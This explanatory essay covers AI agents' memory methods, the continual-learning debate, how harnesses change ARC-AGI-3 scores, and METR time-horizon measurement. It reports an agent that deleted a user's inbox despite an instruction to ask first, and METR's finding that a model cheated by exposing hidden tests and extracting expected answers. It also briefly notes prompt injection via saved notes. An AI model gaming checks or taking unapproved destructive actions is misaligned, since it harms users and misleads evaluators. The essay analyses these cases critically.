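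An agent that keeps running can also try again. If it has a 20% chance of fixing a software bug on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This increase comes from repeated attempts, not from greater skill at fixing bugs, and the extra attempts help only if the agent can tell which one worked. A programmer's automated tests can show this. An agent writing to an angry client has no comparable test of whether its email is tactful, and it can't take back the emails it has already sent.

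Working without supervision doesn't require continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. An agent could arrange a dry-cleaning pickup every week for a year without getting better at it. *Defining AI Agents* lists autonomy and "learning and adaptation" as separate dimensions for a similar reason.

### Notes, retrieval, compaction and weight updates

A model's skills are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* explains that the weights stay fixed after release, whatever documents or preferences users give the model. Anything new has to reach the model through its context window, the text it can read at once.

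Suppose a client rejects the freelancer's invoice because it has no purchase order number. The simplest way for the agent to avoid repeating the mistake is to write a note. OpenClaw agents have a long-term memory file and daily logs, and they can edit their own operating instructions, which the harness shows the model on every turn. Notes are easy to write, and the owner can read and correct them, but they can also distract the model. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Kimi K2.5 kept mentioning a note about an apple when it was irrelevant to the conversation.

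After a few months there may be too many notes to show the model every time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the record of an agent working for several days can't fit in any fixed context window. Retrieval searches the stored notes and shows the model only those that seem relevant, but it can miss the right one. A search for "invoice requirements" might not find a note reading "accounts department wants a reference", and the agent would then send the same faulty invoice again.

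During a long job, compaction produces summaries. *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats these as functionally the same as stored notes, since both are text an AI wrote for later use. The agent has to choose what to keep in a summary before it is clear what will matter. A summary of a morning's billing might record that eleven invoices went out but omit why one came back. OpenClaw reduces this risk by prompting the agent to save important information to its files before compaction, but the model still has to identify what is important.

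An agent that loses a single instruction can do serious damage. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described how her OpenClaw agent deleted her entire inbox, although she had told it to pause and ask for confirmation first. According to Goldman, the setup had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but in the real one the agent lost her original instruction. Yue had to run to her Mac mini to stop it. Compaction is a plausible cause, since a real inbox could produce a much longer record than a test inbox, but Goldman's account doesn't establish this.

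A human assistant who had asked permission every day for weeks would have formed the habit and wouldn't have needed to reread the instruction. The agent's weeks of practice didn't change the model's weights, so the rule existed only as text. The accident illustrates a practical difference between keeping notes and learning, but it is only one anecdote. Goldman also includes a favorable one from the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, whose agent organized his files and drafted three project plans overnight. Companies can also prevent this kind of accident, even if the model doesn't learn, by putting the approval rule in the harness, where the model can't lose it.

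The remaining method is to train the lesson into the model's weights. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages old skills. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a model that writes instructions for updating its own weights from what it has just read. Its training rewards it for absorbing the new material and penalizes it for forgetting earlier material. Mint cites a 2025 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a small model that could solve none of a set of puzzles solved more than 70% after training on notes it had generated. The result is impressive, but it falls far short of showing that a leading model could be updated every night on one person's email.

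Mint suggests that probably only safety concerns are keeping companies from releasing such models. This seems too optimistic about the engineering, because much current research is still about forgetting. The safety concern is real, though, since companies test a model before release, and those tests would soon be out of date if its weights kept changing.

### Whether notes can do the work of learning

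Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, compare an agent's memory to a diary. Someone who writes a lesson in a diary benefits only if they consult it at the right moment, while someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere. They accept that notes were the right choice for today's products, because people can inspect and delete them. But they object to treating a larger collection of notes as growth in the agent's own competence.

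They also try to prove that notes are sometimes a much slower way to acquire a skill. Imagine a firm with *k* billing rules, where each pair of rules combines in its own way. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. An agent has stored *n* worked examples, each covering a different pair, and it handles those pairs perfectly. On a pair it has never seen, the model has to work out the answer from similar examples, and succeeds at most a fraction *a* of the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore at most

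n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

To reach a target accuracy *t*, the agent needs at least

n ≥ N × (t − a) / (1 − a)

With 100 rules there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets 60% of unfamiliar pairs right and the firm wants 90% overall, the agent needs at least 3,713 stored examples. Doubling the number of rules would roughly quadruple that number. A system that trains on the examples could need far fewer, because the number it needs depends on the complexity of the underlying pattern rather than the number of pairs.

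The result depends on *a* staying below the target. If the model can work out 90% of unfamiliar pairs from its notes, the formula requires no stored examples and the advantage of training disappears. An agent might reach that level by writing down the general pattern instead of collecting examples. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and say their theorem does not cover this case. They haven't tested the result on a leading model with equal computing power for both approaches.

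The cited experiments have mixed results. In one, agents that trained on their own reflections outperformed agents that stored them as text, and the gap grew on unfamiliar types of question. In others, retrieval supplied facts very well, or the two approaches generalized about equally. Stored notes seem good enough for remembering a client's billing preferences. Weight updates may be better for a skill that has to transfer to new situations, but how much better is still unclear.

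Persistent notes also make prompt injection more dangerous. If an agent automatically saves what it reads, one malicious email can affect every later session.

### The dispute over continual learning

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known case that AGI requires continual learning, which he calls "a huge bottleneck" in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He argues that employers often find a new hire isn't much use for a few months and then becomes very valuable as they come to understand the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he doubts that a company could automate even a single job by training a fixed set of skills into a model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, also sees continual learning as a major obstacle.

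Sequoia's own podcast has aired this view. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of training by trial and error, estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sutton also has a commercial interest, having cofounded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best reply in a February 2026 interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks that broad training, plus what a model picks up from its context window, "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. A model can read all of a company's code before starting work, while a new programmer might need six months to understand it. Patel objected that programming is unusual because so much of what a worker needs to know is written in the code. Amodei answered that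 this proves his point, because a model can replace months of on-the-job learning with reading when the knowledge is available as text.

Both are probably right about their own examples. An agent can read a client's contract in seconds, but perhaps nobody has written down that the client hates phone calls or always pays after the second reminder. An always-on agent with access to years of email could infer some of this. It would have more trouble with skills that people struggle to describe, such as knowing when people will appreciate a joke.

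Amodei's case also depends on how much experience fits in the context window. Models read text and images as fragments called tokens. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens would hold only about half an hour of computer use, at two screenshots a second. Ten million would hold about six hours, and ten billion about eight months. Text and speech need far fewer tokens, so perhaps 40 million could cover several months of work.

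Amodei regards longer context windows as an engineering problem, but Patel has long been skeptical. According to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), he argued that in the standard design, the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length. Going from two million tokens to a billion would make the text 500 times longer and require 250,000 times as many comparisons. Engineers may find designs that need fewer comparisons, but a bigger window still wouldn't be enough. Epoch AI notes that models running a simulated vending business sometimes went badly off course well before their windows were full.

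Research from 2026 increasingly treats learning as more than a choice between storing notes and updating weights. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) recommends using stored memory for quick adaptation and occasional weight updates for broader lessons. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) asks whether engineers' improvements to the harness should count as learning. If a programmer adds a purchase-order check after the freelancer complains, the system improves because the programmer learned from the complaint.

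*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (October 2026) comes closest to Amodei's view, arguing that continual learning doesn't strictly require constant weight updates. But it concludes that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas had predicted that a satisfying solution to continual learning would arrive in 2026.

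The paper proposes testing whether an agent learns by running it twice on the same tasks, once with its accumulated memory and once with the memory wiped. If the memory makes no difference, testers look for the step that failed, which could be keeping the information, finding it, using it, or doing better because of it. A company that wanted to show its agent learns could give the same unfamiliar jobs to an agent with six months of notes and to a fresh copy.

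Whether AGI needs continual learning depends partly on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires it, and GPT-5's zero for memory storage counted against it. Under Levels of AGI, a system that learned new skills well enough by rereading its notes could qualify. Sequoia's definition requires only that the agent figure things out, even if it has to solve the same problem again later.

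## Separating the model from the software around it

An AI agent's score depends on the model, the harness (the software around the model) and the set of tasks. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 55 puzzle games in one harness and 99.9% on the same games in another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was between the 99.9% and an older model's 7.8%, which came from the first harness. To interpret these scores, we need to know how the games and scoring work and what each harness let the model remember.

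### The games and the scoring

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark in Chollet's series. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes them as turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player has at most five keys and an undo button, and may also be able to click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* discusses a game in which one key rotates a container and another pours paint, and the player has to discover that the aim is to copy a pattern in the corner. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games use no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so general knowledge shouldn't help much.

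ARC Prize tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize summarizes this by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. This is true of the testers as a group, but an individual tester might have failed many of the games.

The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. (If an even number completed it, the baseline is the slower of the two middle players.) The score for a level is

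S = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the agent took. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops an agent that reaches five times the baseline, when success would earn only 4% anyway.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a game has *n* levels and the agent completes the first *k*, the score for the game is

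E = min[ (1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + *n*·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*) ]

The second fraction is the weighted average of the level scores, with zero for unfinished levels. The first fraction prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. If an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, and fails the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%, although it completed four of the five levels. The total score is the average over all the games.

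The paper's text puts the maximum for a level at 115%, but squaring 1.15 gives 132%. The discrepancy affects only how much a fast level can offset a slow one, because the first fraction still limits the score for the game.

Astra's 62.7% therefore doesn't mean it solved 62.7% of the games. The formula also doesn't count thinking, so an agent can reason at great length between moves without losing points. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

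A perfect score is also well above what an ordinary player achieves, partly because the baseline excludes players who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a lower human standard, but its estimate is consistent with the scoring formula.

ARC Prize has changed the baseline once. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline at the launch in March 2026 was the second-best of ten players. At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. In the April revision of the paper, Opus led with 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%. These differences are too small to matter, but they are a reason to check which version of the rules produced a score.

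### Games that developers could have seen

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for a competition. Outside researchers usually have only the public set, so *Schema* (2026), for example, tested its agent on those 25 games and their 183 levels.

A developer who has seen a game can prepare an agent for it. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The official leaderboard therefore doesn't include scores on those games.

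Even if the games stay secret, a company could train a model on thousands of similar ones, which would give the model practice at this kind of puzzle. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with its first two benchmarks. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colors, which the testers hadn't given it. The semi-private games also pass through the computers of the companies whose models ARC Prize is testing. ARC Prize requires those companies not to retain the data, but acknowledges in its testing policy that some could leak over time.

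ARC Prize's paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but its testing policy describes them as harder. In the official harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which supports the paper, though one model's scores aren't enough to settle the question. Either way, we shouldn't treat public and semi-private scores as interchangeable.

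### What each harness lets the model keep

In its own harness, called the Standard harness, ARC Prize tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn, so the model can leave notes for itself. Models such as Astra and Sol also produce private reasoning before they reply, but OpenAI found that the harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

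The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features the model's developer designed for managing long jobs. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts the record when it gets long. By default, neither harness gives models extra tools, such as a way to run code.

A person playing under the Standard harness's rules would forget her thoughts after every move, except those she had written down. Under the adapter's rules, she would remember her thoughts and summarize her older notes when the notebook was full.

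ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
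| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The adapter gave better results for less money at every setting. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. Preserved reasoning probably can't explain the whole gap, since a model that does little private reasoning has little to preserve. Compaction may explain some of the gap, but ARC Prize doesn't report the effect of each feature separately.

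Another odd result is that Astra did twice as well on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because the model, unable to reason privately, did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. Chance may also have played a part, because ARC Prize doesn't average several runs. For the same reason, we can conclude very little from the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% on the adapter.

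OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. When it replaced the official harness with one that retained reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI says that under the official harness, Sol had been working out each game afresh on every turn. The company ran this experiment itself, on public games, and had an obvious interest in showing that Sol's low score was misleading. ARC Prize's later tests of Astra, on games it controls, make the main finding much more credible.

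Before this, ARC Prize had attributed failures on the games to the models. It examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the most common problem was that a model noticed what a key did but never worked out how this helped it win. By its fourth move in the paint game, Opus had identified that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another pour paint, but it didn't combine the two facts into a plan. The harness could hardly have dropped any old messages by the sixth move, so dropped messages cannot have caused the early confusion. The harness might have caused it by losing the model's reasoning, or Opus may simply have been weaker at the game.

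### Which scores can be compared

According to The Next Web, the comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% "ran widely", including in its own launch coverage. The comparison is invalid because the harnesses differ as well as the models. Astra's score comes from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, so the two scores don't show how much of the improvement is due to the model.

The like-for-like comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, both scored at maximum effort on the semi-private games in the Standard harness. The higher score is still about eight times the lower one, and it came from a model that OpenAI released about two months later. Scores for other models in the same harness also rose, from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in the spring to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

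Sol and Astra can't be compared directly with the adapter, because the only score ARC Prize lists for Sol on the semi-private games, 7.8%, was achieved without it. If the adapter tripled Sol's score, as OpenAI's similar harness did on the public games, Sol would get about 23%. That is a guess, but it suggests that The Next Web's headline overstates the harness's role by saying that Astra's score came "from a harness, not the model". OpenAI's harness had the same two features in July, and Sol reached only 38.3% with it. Astra needed the adapter to reach 99.9%, but a weaker model with similar help would probably have scored far lower.

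### Whether a common harness is fairer

ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness on the grounds that every model should face the same conditions. Companies adjust their harnesses to suit their models, so a comparison between two products partly measures how well the engineers built the harnesses. The foundation also argues that a future AGI shouldn't need special help with a new task, since the foundation's human testers solved the games without any.

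The same harness can still suit one model better than another. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, and it argues that developers learn little about what they will get from a test that removes that reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that standardized settings ensure fair comparisons. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older connection that lacked features the Claude models had. If it had, the conditions weren't fully equal even in the common harness.

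The comparison with people favors OpenAI's side, because nobody made the human testers forget their thoughts after every move. Preserving a model's reasoning seems closer to giving it an ordinary memory than to giving it hints. ARC Prize's strongest evidence against harnesses comes from a different kind, which Duke University researchers built while working with three of the games. That harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on a game the researchers hadn't worked with. ARC Prize concludes that specially engineered harnesses don't transfer to unfamiliar games. But its paper doesn't list the game with the 97.1% score among the researchers' three either, so the harness seems to have transferred to some new games and not others.

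The Standard scores are the better starting point for someone choosing between two companies' models for their own software. The adapter score shows what Astra can do with its usual memory features. It also seems more relevant to a claim that a system is AGI, because the claim is about what the system can do, and developers can use these features for any task. ARC Prize would disagree, since it believes an AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. It now plans to publish both scores with clear labels.

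Neither number measures an always-on agent. ARC Prize tested Astra, the model that dots launched with, but a dot also has its own computer, stored memory and approval rules. The closest thing to a test of such a product came in May, when ARC Prize ran a version of OpenClaw's harness that could use memory and run code. The run scored 5.2% on the public games and cost $2,912, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The leaderboard's summary doesn't identify the model, so we can't tell whether the harness helped or hurt the score.

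### Why ARC Prize does not call the result AGI

With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, which is impressive by the benchmark's own standard. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It now says that once the best models understand how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people.

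The foundation still says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". Its president and founders took this position before seeing the result, saying at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the same move always has the same effect. Much ordinary work lacks these features. For example, a freelancer's client may change his mind about the fee, and the freelancer gets no automatic signal that the job is complete.

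ARC Prize describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target and is already planning a successor to its current test. A skeptic could object that the foundation will always find a reason to build another, but under Chollet's definition, an AGI must be able to learn any skill a person can, about as efficiently. Failing at simple games would have been strong evidence against Astra being an AGI. Astra's success removes that evidence but leaves most human skills untested.

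### A vendor's claim of 99.95%

Strands Agents, the maker of an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports a nearly perfect score with Claude Opus 5 in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. It compares this with the model's official score of 30.16% and says the difference shows "how much intelligence gets left on the table without a harness".

The post doesn't specify which set of games Strands used, but it reports that the agent wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games", which matches the size of the public set. The official 30.16% comes from the 55 semi-private games. Strands therefore appears to have changed both the harness and the games, so its comparison can't show how much the harness contributed.

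The agent also had much more help than Opus 5 gets in the official test. It could run commands, search a log of its past moves, and write programs to test its ideas about the game. Strands describes the harness as the minimal one that developers use in their products, but the harness also formats the game's grid as text and manages a queue of moves. Its design borrows from PRO-LONG, a harness whose makers helped ARC Prize with early testing of the benchmark. When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, Astra built small libraries of code for individual games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers could not run code.

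Strands published its code, which makes the result easier to check than many vendors' claims. By the end of July, the community leaderboard also had self-reported scores of 99.0%, 99.9% and 100.0% on the public games, at costs from $400 to about $3,000. ARC Prize doesn't normally verify these scores. Together, the results make it believable that a good model with programming tools can master the 25 public games, but they are much weaker evidence about games the harness's designers had never seen.

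### Results since October

Other companies have since caught up with Astra's higher score. ARC Prize's *Results* listed these scores by late November 2026:

| Model | Listed | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 13 | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 9 | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | November 10 | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | November 17 | 100.00% |

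The list doesn't include the harness for each score. It shows 99.95% for GPT-6, which matches Astra's adapter result, and 7.78% for GPT-5.6, which is a Standard result. A reader who compares the two entries will repeat the mistake The Next Web described. The four new scores look like adapter results, but the list doesn't confirm this.

Three companies score above 97%, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best systems. Many other models still score very low, including an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (5.81%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (2.82%). Without knowing the harness, we can't tell how much of that gap comes from the models. Claude Opus 5.5, the model Duet launched with, has no score on the list.

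### What to record with a score

Before comparing two agent scores, it helps to write down seven facts about each: the model, the harness, the tools, the task set, the number of attempts, the cost and any human help. Here they are for the two nearly perfect scores.

| Fact | Astra, tested by ARC Prize | Opus 5, tested by Strands |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Claude Opus 5, effort not stated |
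| Harness | Provider Adapter, with preserved reasoning and compaction | Strands' own, with a searchable log of the game |
| Tools | No extra tools by default | Command line, text search and files |
| Task set | 55 semi-private games | 25 games, apparently the public set |
| Attempts | One run, the best of six effort settings | Not stated |
| Cost | $18,817 | Not stated |
| Human help | General features for managing long jobs | A design based on a harness already used for these games |

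The number of attempts matters because a company that runs a test ten times and publishes the best result will look better than one that runs it once. Cost matters because a larger budget can buy more reasoning or more attempts. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but all 12 of its published Astra runs cost more than that, so a competitor held to the limit would have been at a disadvantage.

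Human help is the hardest to record because it can be hidden in the harness's instructions. Retrodict, which has the 99.9% score on the community leaderboard, makes its agent check every guess about the rules against the recorded history before making another move. Retrodict's designer came up with this sensible method, and an agent that devised it by itself would deserve more credit.

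## How long and how reliably an agent works alone

The ARC-AGI-3 games test how an agent copes with something new, but an always-on agent may also have to finish a job that would take a person all day. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it, that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with estimated time horizons of at least 16 hours at the 50% rate and 3 hours 6 minutes at the 80% rate.

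These horizons measure how difficult a task is, and METR explicitly rejects reading them as the length of time an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so Mythos might finish a task that takes a person 16 hours in a few hours. The OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues left running for two weeks mostly waited for instructions, so we can't infer their horizons from their hundreds of hours of uptime.

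### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with a clear goal that a program can check. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the longer tasks from 2025, which is to write code that matches payments from different time zones and currencies without processing any twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

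METR times a task by paying skilled professionals to complete it as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one programmer one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.

METR then runs the agent six times on every task, up to a limit on time and text, and records how often it succeeds. Finally, it fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The logarithm makes the step from one hour to two the same size as the step from eight hours to 16. The curve is

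p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β]

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2. Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any success rate *q*:

t = h × [(1 − q) / q]^(1/β)

For Mythos, suppose that *h* is exactly 16 hours. The 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes then requires a β of about 0.84, and the same curve gives the lengths for stricter success rates:

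| Success rate | Task length in human time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | METR's minimum, treated as exact |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 95% | About 29 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | About 4 minutes | Calculated from the curve |

For an agent to succeed 19 times out of 20, the relevant task length is therefore about half an hour rather than two working days. The 29-minute figure is only an illustration. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the 95% figure would drop below 14 minutes, so an apparently better model would look worse on short tasks. The 80% figure is also in some doubt. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives it as 4 hours, which would raise the 95% figure to about 51 minutes.

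The shape of METR's curve is also a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but the assumption holds fairly well outside that range. Therefore, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and METR's curve is least trustworthy between 2 and 30 minutes, the range that includes the 29 minutes.

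METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent can do and some that it can't, but it has nearly run out of tasks that the best models can't do. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. The estimate was twice the one for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but some of the increase could be chance because the interval is so wide.

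METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January version of the test, had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Errors in a few of these estimates could therefore change a top model's time horizon by hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, which is why the Mythos figure is a minimum.

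Changing the tasks can also change the result for the same model. When METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected some of the old ones, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR also switched harnesses at the same time, but this had less effect. On the old tasks, the switch changed Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 289 minutes to 270 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164, differences that chance could easily explain. The harness seems to matter much less here than it did for Astra in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

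Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its human times on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR agrees that these times are probably too long, but for a different reason. Its contractors are new to each project, whereas a professional usually knows it already. A bookkeeper who has handled a client's accounts for years might reconcile them in an hour, while a newcomer needs five, and METR would call this a five-hour task. Naam reports estimates that newcomers can take up to ten times as long. Leaving out failed attempts may shorten the measured times for hard tasks, since the slowest workers are presumably the most likely to give up.

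Marcus considers it a mistake to measure difficulty by human time at all. Retyping a phone book, for example, would take a person weeks but a computer almost no time. METR's rules exclude the most obvious cases of this kind. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task has to be a single piece of work, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals another fault. Fithian's results suggest that human time predicts difficulty reasonably well for tasks longer than half an hour, at least in these fields.

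### When the agent cheats

An AI agent can fool a program that checks its answers automatically. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests it would have to pass. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

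METR's estimate of Sol's horizon depends heavily on how METR counts runs in which the model cheated. For the same set of runs, the estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours when they were left out, and over 270 hours when they counted as successes.

The estimates vary so widely partly because there are few long tasks. If an agent passes most of the hardest tasks, there are hardly any failures to show where the curve should bend, and the estimate rises sharply. Only the lowest figure seems useful to a client, because someone who hires an agent to reconcile accounts doesn't want it to cheat by finding the bank's answers.

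The lowest figure can also be wrong. It can be too high if some cheating escapes notice, although METR has people review runs that its automatic checks flag, or too low if the agent cheated on a task it could have solved honestly because cheating was easier. METR believes the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so Sol might cheat less, or more, in another company's harness. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. That limits the post's independence, but OpenAI probably did not shape a finding this awkward for it.

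### How fast horizons are growing

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), METR's original study, found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3. The January 2026 update gives three growth rates, depending on which models it includes.

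| Models released | Time to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

An agent's 16-hour horizon would grow to about 58 hours after a year at the slowest rate and about 275 hours at the fastest. The fastest rate is based on the fewest models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it. Revising the tasks and the harness alone shortened its doubling time from 109 days to 89. The slowest rate is based on more data, but much of that data comes from models such as GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph. Results from such models seem unlikely to be good evidence of the pace in 2026.

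METR published a larger update on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

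These figures are plausible but third-hand, so they deserve some caution. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year, which is also the rate in *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. If Faisal's figure is right, growth hadn't slowed by November. We can't calculate a growth rate from Mythos's 16 hours and Astra's work week, because the 16 hours is a minimum and the tasks had changed in between.

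The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports another METR finding from November, that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. This finding is separate from the trend above. The scores come from an index of general benchmark performance, so the 1.9 can't be converted into hours of work.

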